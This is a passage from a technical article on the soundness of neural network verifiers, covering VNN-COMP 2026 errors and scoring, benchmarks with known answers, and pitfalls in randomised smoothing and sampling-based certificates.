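| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |
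| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |

The false certificates are concentrated in a few network designs, as one would expect if each came from faulty code for one kind of layer. Marabou's 2023 version was wrong on 19 of the 20 vision-transformer problems, which fits its record in that year's competition. Its developers suspect a fault in how it interacts with the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic problems, but nobody has found the exact cause.

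The zeros are weaker evidence of correct code than they appear, because PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved nothing on the ten boxes without planted counterexamples in any average-pooling network. A tool that hardly ever returns "holds" for a type of network will hardly ever return it falsely, even if its code has bugs.

The ten false certificates on average-pooling networks came from one mistake in auto_LiRPA, a library that both alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average. The designer chooses the size of the window and the stride, the distance the window moves between averages. The library computed bounds as if the two were always equal, so that the windows never overlapped. When they weren't equal, it computed wrong bounds without reporting an error.

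A small made-up layer shows how this assumption can lead to a false certificate. Suppose the layer receives three values a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and averages them with a window of two and a stride of one. The averages are p = (a + b)/2 and q = (b + c)/2. If the margin is 1.8 − p − q, then:

margin = 1.8 − a/2 − b − c/2

Its minimum is −0.2, when all three values are 1, so the property is false. Code written for windows that don't overlap might count b in only one of them. It would then compute 1.8 − a/2 − b/2 − c/2, find a minimum of 0.3, and return "holds". The bug in auto_LiRPA may have differed in detail, but it was also a failure to handle the overlap.

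Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers have since adopted the fix. Before then, comparing the two verifiers would have given false confidence, because on one network both certified all nine false properties when they split activations. Agreement between verifiers is good evidence only if they don't share the code that might be wrong. SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant, also uses auto_LiRPA, and several others rely on Gurobi.

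### How large a bug has to be

To learn which bugs SoundnessBench can detect, Zhou and colleagues added bugs to alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested the altered verifiers on four networks of the same design. One bug shrank the input box and the bounds on internal values by a chosen fraction. The other randomly discarded a fraction of the new subproblems without checking them each time the verifier branched.

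Only large bugs produced any false certificates. The shrinking had to reach 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool. The verifier had to discard 38% to 45% of its new subproblems at every step, so one that discarded a third would have passed.

The planted counterexamples lie so close to the corners that shrinking the box by just over 2% excludes them. The property may well then be true, but the verifier still has to prove it. A bug causes a false certificate only if the verifier returns "holds". The hidden pockets make these networks hard to analyse, and the tools probably ran out of time before their bounds became positive.

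SoundnessBench is therefore good at finding serious mistakes in the code for particular layers, like the one in auto_LiRPA. It provides almost no evidence about rounding errors, which shift bounds by millionths or less on ordinary networks. Future attacks may also find its hidden counterexamples, so Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks as stronger attacks appear. The 2026 competition used a version with 60 problems, and alpha-beta-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of them.

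### Networks built from logical formulas

The SAT ReLU benchmark provides known answers without any training. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logical formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, and turned each one into a network. The network's property is false exactly when its formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true.

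Each formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for every variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause "A or not B or C", a suitable hidden unit is:

ReLU(b − a − c)

This is 1 when the clause fails, which happens only if A and C are false and B is true, and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. If the first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, it reaches 1 only when all the clauses are true.

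Inputs such as 0.5 have no logical meaning, so the network must also exclude them. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output can sum this expression over all the variables. A counterexample must then make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, which only a satisfying assignment can do. This construction uses one hidden unit per clause and two per variable, the same number as Manino's networks.

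In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 problems correctly, while SuperSimple made 14 errors and CORA made one. The networks in these problems have a single hidden layer and use only ReLU activations. A perfect score therefore provides no evidence that a tool handles convolution, pooling or attention correctly, and a tool with the auto_LiRPA bug could pass every test.

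### Fuzzing and differential testing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Crashes are obvious, but a fuzzer for an SMT solver or a network verifier also needs a way to recognise wrong answers, such as an incorrect "holds". SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU both provide one by choosing the correct answer before building the problem. Zhou and colleagues compare their small artificial networks to the simple inputs that fuzzers use, which also expose bugs without resembling realistic inputs.

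Differential testing means running several tools on the same problem and investigating any disagreement. The annual competition does this on a large scale, although its purpose is to rank the tools. Differential testing can miss a mistake that the tools share, and it provides no comparison when only one tool can answer.

A tester can also change a problem in a way that can't change its answer. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. In the two-input network from earlier sections, the value x₁ − x₂ always lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so its ReLU never switches off. For any value z, however:

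z = ReLU(z − 0.4) − ReLU(0.4 − z) + 0.4

Replacing the original unit with this expression gives the verifier two units that can each be on or off. If the verifier returns "holds" for one version of the network and "violated" for the other, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the right answer. ReluSplitter was designed to produce harder benchmarks, but the same pairs of networks also test soundness.

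ACT checks its own bounds by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the intermediate values with its computed bounds. Suppose a bug gives x₁ − x₂ the range [0.25, 0.6]. The input (0.41, 0.19) produces 0.22, which is outside this range, so the bound is wrong. The check works even if the property being verified is true, so it can find a bug before the bug causes a false certificate.

The check is much better at finding large errors than small ones. Values below 0.25 occur on about 3% of the box, so 100 random inputs have a 96% chance of revealing the bug. If the faulty lower bound were 0.201, 100 inputs would have roughly a 0.1% chance. ACT still gave ten incorrect results in the 2026 competition, so a check like this doesn't prevent every mistake.

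When a test reveals a bug, the network that triggers it may be too large to study by hand. DelBugV removes parts of such a network as long as the verifier still gives the wrong answer. The developer can then look for the cause in a much smaller network, but another test must find the failure first.

### How the competition judges counterexamples

The competition penalises a false "holds" only when another tool submits a valid counterexample, so the definition of "valid" affects which false certificates are found. The organisers changed that definition in 2026.

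Earlier competitions accepted an input as a counterexample if it came within a fixed tolerance of meeting the conditions for one. The tolerance allowed for small rounding differences between a verifier and the program that checked its answer, but it also meant that a true property could have an accepted counterexample. Suppose the two-input network has a bias of 0.00005. Its smallest margin is then 0.00005, so the property is true and a sound verifier can prove it. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, any input with x₂ = 0 would have counted as a counterexample, so two tools could have given opposite answers and both been right under the rules.

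The organisers now run every submitted input through one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. The input must lie exactly inside the box. The result then depends on the margin that this program computes:

| Submitted input | Margin computed | Points for "violated" | Can refute another tool's "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the box | −0.01 | +10 | yes |
| inside the box | 0.00005 | +10 | no |
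| inside the box | 0.01 | −150 | no |
| just outside the box | −0.01 | −150 | no |

The second row is a compromise. A tool whose input misses by less than 0.0001 keeps its points, since rounding may be the cause, but the input is too doubtful to count against a tool that returned "holds". The last row requires care with number formats, because rounding 0.6 to float32 gives about 0.60000002, which is outside a box that ends at 0.6.

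The results appear to include a case of this compromise. On a benchmark of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, alpha-beta-CROWN returned "holds" for 34 and "violated" for the other 16. PyRAT and vibecheck each returned "violated" for 17. Each of them must therefore have contradicted alpha-beta-CROWN on at least one problem, yet no tool lost points. Alpha-beta-CROWN would have lost 150 points for a fully valid counterexample, so the other tools' counterexamples were probably within the tolerance but not exact. The scores don't show which answer is correct.

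Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't remove the problem completely, because ONNX Runtime also rounds. In effect, the competition judges certificates against one particular deployed network. Another program might compute a different margin for a borderline input, making a valid counterexample invalid.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for each tool, where CE stands for counterexample. This count combines two very different failures, a false "holds" and a "violated" with an invalid or missing counterexample. Readers can separate some of these cases using the results for individual benchmarks.

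| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | probably almost all invalid counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | SafeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) | could be either |
| nnenum | 58 | SafeNLP (54), three others (4) | could be either |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | could be either |
| ACT | 10 | a distribution-shift benchmark (7), ACAS Xu (3) | at least two probably invalid counterexamples |
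| SobolBox | 2 | an image-generation benchmark | could be either |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | could be either |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | could be either |

Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The results fit his explanation, since Agate received no credit for a counterexample on any benchmark. On SafeNLP, which tests networks that classify sentences, Agate made 661 errors and alpha-beta-CROWN found 662 counterexamples, so Agate seems to have found most of the counterexamples and recorded them wrongly. On another benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194 properties without a penalty, so Agate's one error there can't have been a false claim that a property holds.

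The same reasoning applies to ACT on ACAS Xu. Other tools proved 139 of the 186 properties and found counterexamples for the other 47. ACT received credit for 46 of the 47 counterexamples, so at most one of its three errors is likely to be a false "holds".

For the other tools, the totals don't separate errors by type. NeuralSAT's 86 errors on SafeNLP could all be false certificates, or they could all be badly written counterexamples, which are much less serious. Excluding Agate, the tools made 180 errors and gave 12,948 "holds" answers that earned points. The competition therefore exposed at most about 180 false certificates from these tools, but the 12,948 accepted answers may include more that no tool refuted.

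### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 2,278.6 points to alpha-beta-CROWN's 2,344.0, and it does not appear in the list of errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning written mainly by instructing an AI system. It combines established methods, including linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU.

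Vibecheck's record is good evidence that its code has no obvious faults. It gave 1,947 "holds" answers in the main part of the competition, and no tool refuted any of them. Of these, 1,286 were on benchmarks where alpha-beta-CROWN answered every question, so a second verifier could have contradicted them. Vibecheck answered all 100 SAT ReLU problems correctly, and on SoundnessBench it returned "holds" for 14 problems and found counterexamples for 39.

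This evidence has the same gaps as the evidence for any other entrant. On the vision transformers, vibecheck returned "holds" for 111 images, and no tool found a counterexample for any image in that benchmark. Many of the benchmarks also come from earlier competitions with published results. Developers can compare a new tool's answers with those results and correct the tool until the answers match, whether they write the code themselves or have an AI system write it. These corrections make the tool more reliable on the kinds of network in the benchmarks, but a mistake like auto_LiRPA's could remain in code that the benchmarks never run.

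Vibecheck's success shows that building a verifier that performs well no longer takes years of programming. If many more people can now build one, users will come across more verifiers whose code few experts have read, and tests with known answers will matter more.

### What the scoring rewards

The year before, the competition also awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. If the organisers catch every mistake, answering "holds" raises a tool's expected score only when the tool is more than 93.75% confident. An undetected false "holds" also earns 10 points, so a tool needs less confidence if some mistakes go undetected.

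Let q be the chance that the property is false, and d the chance that another tool exposes a false "holds". A tool that returns "holds" loses 150 points with probability qd and gains 10 otherwise:

expected points = 10(1 − qd) − 150qd = 10 − 160qd

This is positive whenever qd is below 1/16.

| Chance that another tool exposes a false "holds" | Confidence above which "holds" pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93.75% |
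| 50% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 68.75% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| below 6.25% | none needed |

In the last row, a tool would gain on average by returning "holds" even if the property were false. This row also covers the hardest problems, where a certificate would be most impressive and other tools are least able to check it.

In the main part of the 2026 competition, no tool produced a valid counterexample for any problem in four of the 24 benchmarks. These four contain 484 problems, including the 200 on vision transformers. A program that answered "holds" for all 484 without examining the networks, and "unknown" for every other problem, would have scored 400 points with no penalties. SobolBox, whose developer calls its sampling-based "holds" answers unsound, scored 450.8, and nnenum scored 489.3.

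The organisers' method of combining benchmark scores also limits the penalty for errors. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others a proportional share, but a negative total counts as zero, so once a tool is below zero on a benchmark, further mistakes there don't lower its overall score. Agate's −97,530 on SafeNLP therefore lowered its overall score no more than −10 would have.

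Errors can still affect the ranking. NeuralSAT finished fourth with 1,725.5 points after penalties for wrong answers reduced its scores on SafeNLP and SoundnessBench to zero. If it had returned "unknown" instead of each wrong answer, it would have gained about 140 points and overtaken PyRAT, which came third with 1,813.6. On SoundnessBench, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems and vibecheck solved 53, but alpha-beta-CROWN ranked below vibecheck because of its single error.

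Under these rules, a high score is weak evidence of soundness, because the scoring treats an unrefuted "holds" as correct. There is no evidence that any team has exploited this by guessing. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers, where they exist, to judge future results. In the longer term, they aim to require a proof with every "holds", which would end the dependence on other tools to find counterexamples.

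## Certificates that hold with a stated probability

For any fixed input, the random draws in randomised smoothing produce a false certificate with probability at most α, which users normally set to 0.001. This bound comes from a theorem about noise and a standard statistical calculation, so it holds only if the tool draws and counts its samples as they assume.

### From noisy votes to a radius

Most tools follow the procedure of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It takes any classifier, known as the base classifier, and adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. To certify an input x, the tool does the following:

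1. It runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and takes the most common class, A, as its guess.
2. It runs the base classifier on 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many get class A.
3. From this count it computes a lower bound p on the true probability that a noisy copy of x gets class A.
4. If p is above 1/2, it returns class A and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The second step needs new copies because class A may have won the first vote partly by luck.

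The lower bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a method from 1934. It rules out each value of the true probability for which the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one is α or less. The bound is the lowest value that remains. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get class A, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ.

The theorem behind the last step considers the worst possible base classifier. Of all base classifiers that give class A with probability p at x, the one whose probability of class A falls the most when an attacker moves x by a distance d has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p keeps at least this probability, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is valid for any network. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor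 Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) reports that earlier proofs gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

For example, the label of the two-input network with bias −0.01 changes at x₂ = 0.005, which is 0.095 from the centre of the box. With σ = 0.05, a noisy copy of the centre keeps its label unless the noise lowers x₂ by at least 1.9 standard deviations, so the true probability is 0.971. The exact radius is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, the same as the distance to the boundary. A typical run counts about 97,130 votes out of 100,000 and certifies a radius of about 0.094. The certificate is false only if the count is above about 97,290, which happens in roughly one run in a thousand.

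This example has no slack because the boundary is flat near the centre. For most networks, the smoothed classifier is probably robust beyond R, so an overestimate of p doesn't always produce a false certificate, and the true error rate should be below α.

R is a straight-line distance, whereas most certificates in the earlier sections cover boxes. To cover a box with ε = 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, R must be about 0.43.

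### The smoothed classifier and the deployed vote

The certificate applies to an ideal smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over all possible noise. It doesn't cover the base network, and it doesn't directly cover the program in use, which can count only a limited number of votes.

Cohen and colleagues use a separate procedure for prediction. It returns the most common class if its lead over the runner-up passes a statistical test, and otherwise abstains. For each input, the chance that it returns a different class from the ideal classifier is at most α. A user who relies on both a certificate and a prediction therefore runs two risks of error, since either could be wrong by chance. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

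An attacker can make the program abstain far more often without leaving the certified region or making the certificate false. Suppose the certified radius is 2.29σ and the attacker moves the input by 2.2σ. The share of votes for class A could then be as low as Φ(0.09), or 54%. With 100 copies and two competing classes, the test at α = 0.001 requires at least 67 votes, so the program could abstain more than 99% of the time.

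A smaller radius avoids this. The vote share stays above 70% within σ(Φ⁻¹(0.989) − Φ⁻¹(0.7)), or 1.77σ, and at that share 1,000 copies are practically always enough.

Leaving out the test is riskier, because the program then returns wrong classes instead of abstaining. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) takes a plain majority vote over 20 noisy copies when it tests a system against attacks. If the true share for class A is 60%, this vote goes to the other class about 13% of the time and ends in a tie another 12%. The attacks succeeded less often than the certificates allowed for, which the paper presents as a consistency check. This is weak evidence, since the attacks were designed against a different model and may have been poor.

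### What the probability is over

Because α refers only to the tool's random draws, it does not measure how often inputs in practice will be robust, and each new input needs its own run.

The probability that an issued certificate is false can differ greatly from α. Suppose someone asks for certificates at radius 1 on 10,000 images, and the smoothed classifier isn't robust at that radius on 5,000 of them. With α = 0.001, the tool should issue at most five false certificates on average. Five false certificates would be about one in 800 if the tool issued 4,000 in total, but a quarter of the total if it issued only 20 at the same α.

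Voráček (2024) writes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that confidence intervals "provide no guarantees post-hoc for any individual estimation". His improvement to the Clopper–Pearson interval illustrates this. The standard interval is too cautious, and it never fails when the true probability is above α^(1/n), where n is the number of copies. Voráček's version uses a random number W between 0 and 1 to raise the bound, so that the chance of failure is exactly α.

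If all n copies agree, the new bound is (α/W)^(1/n). When the extra draw W is below α, the formula rules out every probability below 1, which corresponds to an unlimited radius. This happens once in a thousand runs, which is within the allowed error rate α. But anyone who sees an unlimited radius knows it came from the extra draw and not from the network's answers, so they shouldn't put 99.9% confidence in it.

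### Many certificates at once

Even if all n noisy copies get class A, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that class's probability is only α^(1/n), so the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.999931 and the largest radius is 3.81σ. More copies raise this limit slowly. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 agreeing copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

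An error rate of 0.001 allows an average of up to ten false certificates over 10,000 images. Someone who needs all the certificates to be correct can divide the permitted error among the images, because the chance of at least one false certificate is never more than the sum of the individual chances, even if the errors are related.

| α for each image | Largest radius with 100,000 copies | Expected false certificates among 10,000 (at most) | Chance of at least one (at most) |
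|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.81σ | 10 | no useful limit |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.68σ | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.60σ | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.53σ | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

Reducing α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁷ shrinks the largest radius by only about 6%, because the bound depends on the logarithm of α. For the image with 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius drops from 2.29σ to 2.27σ. The loss is so small that there is little reason to publish results for a whole test set at α = 0.001.

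Sometimes the user only needs to know what share of the test set is robust. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for estimating this share that allows for a few false certificates. They certified correct answers for 43% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.5. Their formula gives a lower bound of 42.8% on the true share, with 99.9% confidence. For a sample of 500 ImageNet images, a certified share of 49% gives a lower bound of 48.0%. The formula assumes that the tool draws separate noise for each image.

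A single certificate can also depend on several bounds. The method above assumes that all votes not cast for class A go to one rival. If a tool also computes an upper bound q on the strongest rival's probability, it can use the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With p = 0.45 and q = 0.10, this radius is 0.58σ, whereas the usual method abstains because p is below 1/2. Both bounds then have to be correct, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that constructing them requires extra care because they come from the same votes.

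*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) uses three bounds in some of its certificates and applies a standard correction so that all three hold at once. It states that α is 0.01 but that each certificate holds with probability 99.9%. One of these figures must be wrong, since an α of 0.01 corresponds to 99%.

### Losing the guarantee through reruns and selection

A user can invalidate α without changing any code, most simply by rerunning the tool until it gives the desired answer. In the two-input example, the true radius is 0.095 and each run has about a one in a thousand chance of certifying a larger one. Someone who reruns the tool until that happens will need about a thousand runs on average, and the resulting certificate will be false. If they report only the last run, it will look like an ordinary certificate with α = 0.001.

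Choosing σ after seeing the results causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If a user tries ten noise levels and keeps the largest radius, the chance of a false certificate can be as high as 10α. They could choose σ on separate images first, or divide α by ten.

Choosing a different σ for each input also violates the theorem's assumption that σ is the same at x and at every nearby input. If the deployed system would use σ = 0.5 at x and σ = 0.25 at a neighbour, the certificate describes a different classifier from the one deployed.

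Discarding votes can be just as harmful. Suppose a tool drops every noisy copy on which the base classifier is unsure. Of 100,000 copies, 40,000 get class A, 1,000 get class B, and the tool drops the other 59,000. Class A has 97.6% of the remaining votes, which suggests a radius of 1.97σ. But the theorem applies to shares of all the copies, which are 40% and 1%. With those shares, the formula with two bounds gives a radius of only 1.04σ, even before allowing for sampling error.

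The base classifier must also classify each noisy copy independently of the others. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. The tool would certify the first class with a large radius, but the certificate would be worthless because the classifier later switches to the other class.

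### Stopping early with confidence sequences

Drawing 100,000 copies is often wasteful. After ten copies it may already be clear that the tool can't certify an input, and stopping to abstain is harmless. But if the tool checks the count repeatedly and issues a certificate the first time the bound is high enough, each check adds another chance of a false certificate. Adding more copies after a failed attempt has the same effect because, as Voráček notes, the first test has already used up the allowed failure probability.

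His solution is a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every sample. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals simultaneously contain the true probability, so the tool can stop or continue sampling at any point.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to compute a new interval only when the number of samples reaches 2, 4, 8 and so on, and to give each interval a share of α. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The interval at 131,072 samples gets 1/306 of α. If all the copies agree at that point, the largest radius is 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ for a single planned test of the same size.

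Another way to test whether the probability of class A is 0.9 is to imagine a gambler who bets on each vote, at odds that would be fair if the probability were 0.9. The gambler starts with 1 unit and always puts 99% of the money on class A. Each vote for A multiplies the money by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and each vote against multiplies it by 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. If the true probability is 0.9, the money stays the same on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 units is at most one in a thousand. After 73 votes for A in a row, the gambler has more than 1,000 units, and the tool can rule out 0.9 at α = 0.001. A single planned test would need 66 votes, so being free to stop at any time requires seven more.

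Voráček compared both methods with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tests at up to four fixed sample sizes and divides α equally among them. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiable at a given radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed sample sizes | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
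| Intervals at 2, 4, 8, … samples | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

All of these are far below 100,000. The saving applies when the user chooses the radius in advance. Even then, an image whose true probability is close to the required one can take many more samples. A user who wants the largest possible radius also needs the extra samples.

### Rounding errors in the noise

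The theorem depends on overlap between the noisy copies of x and those of its neighbours. If the same noisy image could have come from x or from a neighbour, the votes at x are also evidence about that neighbour. In exact arithmetic, normally distributed noise guarantees this overlap.

Floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a randomised smoothing certificate. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, the rounding depends on that value and leaves traces of it in the sum. Each trace is faint, but an image has thousands of values, and their traces can be combined. Voráček and Hein estimate that many CIFAR-10 images have a neighbour, differing by no more than 2/255 in any value, such that a noisy copy of the original has at most a 2 × 10⁻⁷ chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the neighbour. A base classifier built to detect the traces can therefore recognise the original image and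 give it a different label from its neighbours.

In their simplest example, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26, although the smoothed classifier gives a different label at a distance of about 0.8. They also constructed a two-class classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The standard procedure certifies all of them at a radius of 3, but each has a counterexample within a distance of 1. The procedure makes these errors on nearly every run, so they are not due to unlucky draws, and neither a smaller α nor more samples would help.

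Their repair rounds each noisy image to whole brightness levels before the network receives it. The theorem allows any base classifier, so the rounding step can count as part of the classifier. The tool can then draw each rounded brightness level directly, using random whole numbers and probabilities calculated to high precision, instead of adding noise to the image. The only remaining assumption about the noise is that the computer has a source of fair coin tosses. In the simplest example, the repaired tool certifies a radius of 0.6, which doesn't reach the counterexample.

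For ordinary networks, the repair barely changes the share of images certified and can add very little time. On 500 CIFAR-10 images and four noise levels, the share certified at each radius changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when the tool drew the noise once and reused it for every image, but 31.7 seconds when it drew new noise for each image.

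Reusing the noise leaves each certificate valid, but one unlucky draw can now affect many images. The formula that turned 43% into 42.8% no longer holds, because it requires independent errors, but the expected number of false certificates and the table of α values still apply. The noise must also stay hidden from anyone who could still change the network or choose the images, since the guarantee assumes that both are fixed before the draw.

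The small differences on ordinary networks suggest that rounding rarely matters unless someone builds a network to exploit it. Voráček and Hein point out that this isn't proof, and that a dishonest company could obtain impressive certificates on a test set it already knows.

Differential privacy has the same problem, because its guarantees also rely on exact noise. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a noise generator with machine-checked proofs that uses fractions throughout to avoid rounding. It samples from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which Voráček and Hein distinguish from their rounded normal distribution, so a smoothing tool couldn't adopt it without a new proof. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) is closer to Voráček and Hein's repair. Its noise is discrete but has the guarantees of exact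 normal noise, because it is equivalent to processing that noise further.

### Weak random-number generators

Even the repaired procedure relies on random numbers, which most computers generate with a formula whose output only looks random. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that an attacker who makes small changes to the generator can cause a smoothing tool to overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute, at their default settings.

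The attacker needs access to the software that supplies the random numbers, so this attack is mainly a danger when the person relying on the certificate doesn't control the machine that produced it. The attack leaves the network and the smoothing code unchanged, so inspecting them wouldn't reveal it. The random-number generator therefore belongs to the trusted base, along with the code that turns its output into noise.

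### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for certificates. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies confidence sequences to base classifiers that return scores instead of single votes.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with direct calculation in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They report that the method needs nearly a tenth of the usual computation per image, runs up to 494 times faster on small devices, and preserves the formal guarantee. However, Clopper–Pearson intervals account only for chance variation in vote counts. If a tool approximates the vote shares instead, its certificates are sound only if the approximation's error has a proven bound.

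*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers what its subtitle calls "proxy certificates with marginal guarantees". In statistics, a marginal guarantee usually holds on average over inputs from some distribution, not for each individual input. A user could rely on it for the overall error rate on ordinary traffic, but not for an input that an attacker chose because its certificate is false.

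## Verifiers that sample the input region

A sampling verifier draws random inputs from the region, runs the network on each one, and returns "holds" if every margin is positive. It is simpler than randomised smoothing, which certifies a modified classifier instead of the original. Sampling works for any network that can be run, but a "holds" answer supports only the claim that the margin is positive for most inputs in the region, and even that claim can be false if the sample is unlucky.

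### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction v of the region violates the property. One random draw misses the violations with probability 1 − v, so n independent draws all miss them with probability

(1 − v)ⁿ ≤ e^(−vn)

If a fraction v of the region violates the property, the probability that n independent uniform draws all miss the violations is (1 − v)^n, which is at most α whenever v is at least ln(1/α)/n. So if n draws find no violation, then with confidence 1 − α, at most about ln(1/α)/n of the region violates the property.

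With n = 1,000,000 and α = 0.001, ln(1/α) is 6.9, so the limit is about 7 in a million. Lowering it to 7 in a billion takes a billion draws. Raising the confidence by lowering α to 10⁻⁶ only doubles the number of draws needed for the same limit. The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, which makes sampling attractive for networks that are too large for other verifiers.

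The robustness property may still be false. If the two-input network has a bias of −0.000001, it violates the property on a strip covering 2.5 millionths of its box, which is within the limit of 7 millionths.

The same reasoning applies to scores as well as yes-or-no tests. *SAVER* (2024) describes a Python toolbox in which the user chooses an input distribution, a confidence level and the required probability of satisfying a specification. The toolbox computes the number of samples needed, scores each output against the specification, and returns the largest score as the amount by which to adjust the specification. After n draws, at most about ln(1/α)/n of the inputs score higher than this maximum, with confidence 1 − α.

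### Why a clean sample is weak evidence against attacks

For an image with 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the inputs that change no pixel by more than 0.09 form a smaller cube inside the region, with 90% of its side length. This cube fills 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶, of the region's volume. A network could misclassify nearly every input in the cube, and a million draws from the region would have about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of finding one. At a billion draws per second, finding one would take on average more than a billion times the age of the universe.

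A typical random draw changes about 78 of the pixels by more than 0.09. A sample of feasible size therefore contains no input available to an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.09, although a certificate at ε = 0.1 is supposed to cover all such inputs.

Sampling can miss failures even in a simple linear classifier, not only in a very strange network that fails throughout the inner cube. Suppose the margin is 16 minus the sum of the changes to the 784 pixels. In a random draw, increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of only 1.6, and fewer than one draw in 10²¹ brings the margin down to zero. An attacker can eliminate the margin by raising every pixel by 0.021, about a fifth of the permitted change.

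### When inputs vary by chance

The guarantee is appropriate when the inputs follow the distribution that the verifier sampled and nobody chooses them to cause a failure. Sensor noise is the usual example. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) argues that most practical applications have some acceptable level of risk. A network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car almost certainly can't be made perfectly robust, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough.

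Whether a failure rate of 7 in a million is safe enough depends on how often the network runs. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a network that failed on 7 in a million of them would fail about once every four hours.

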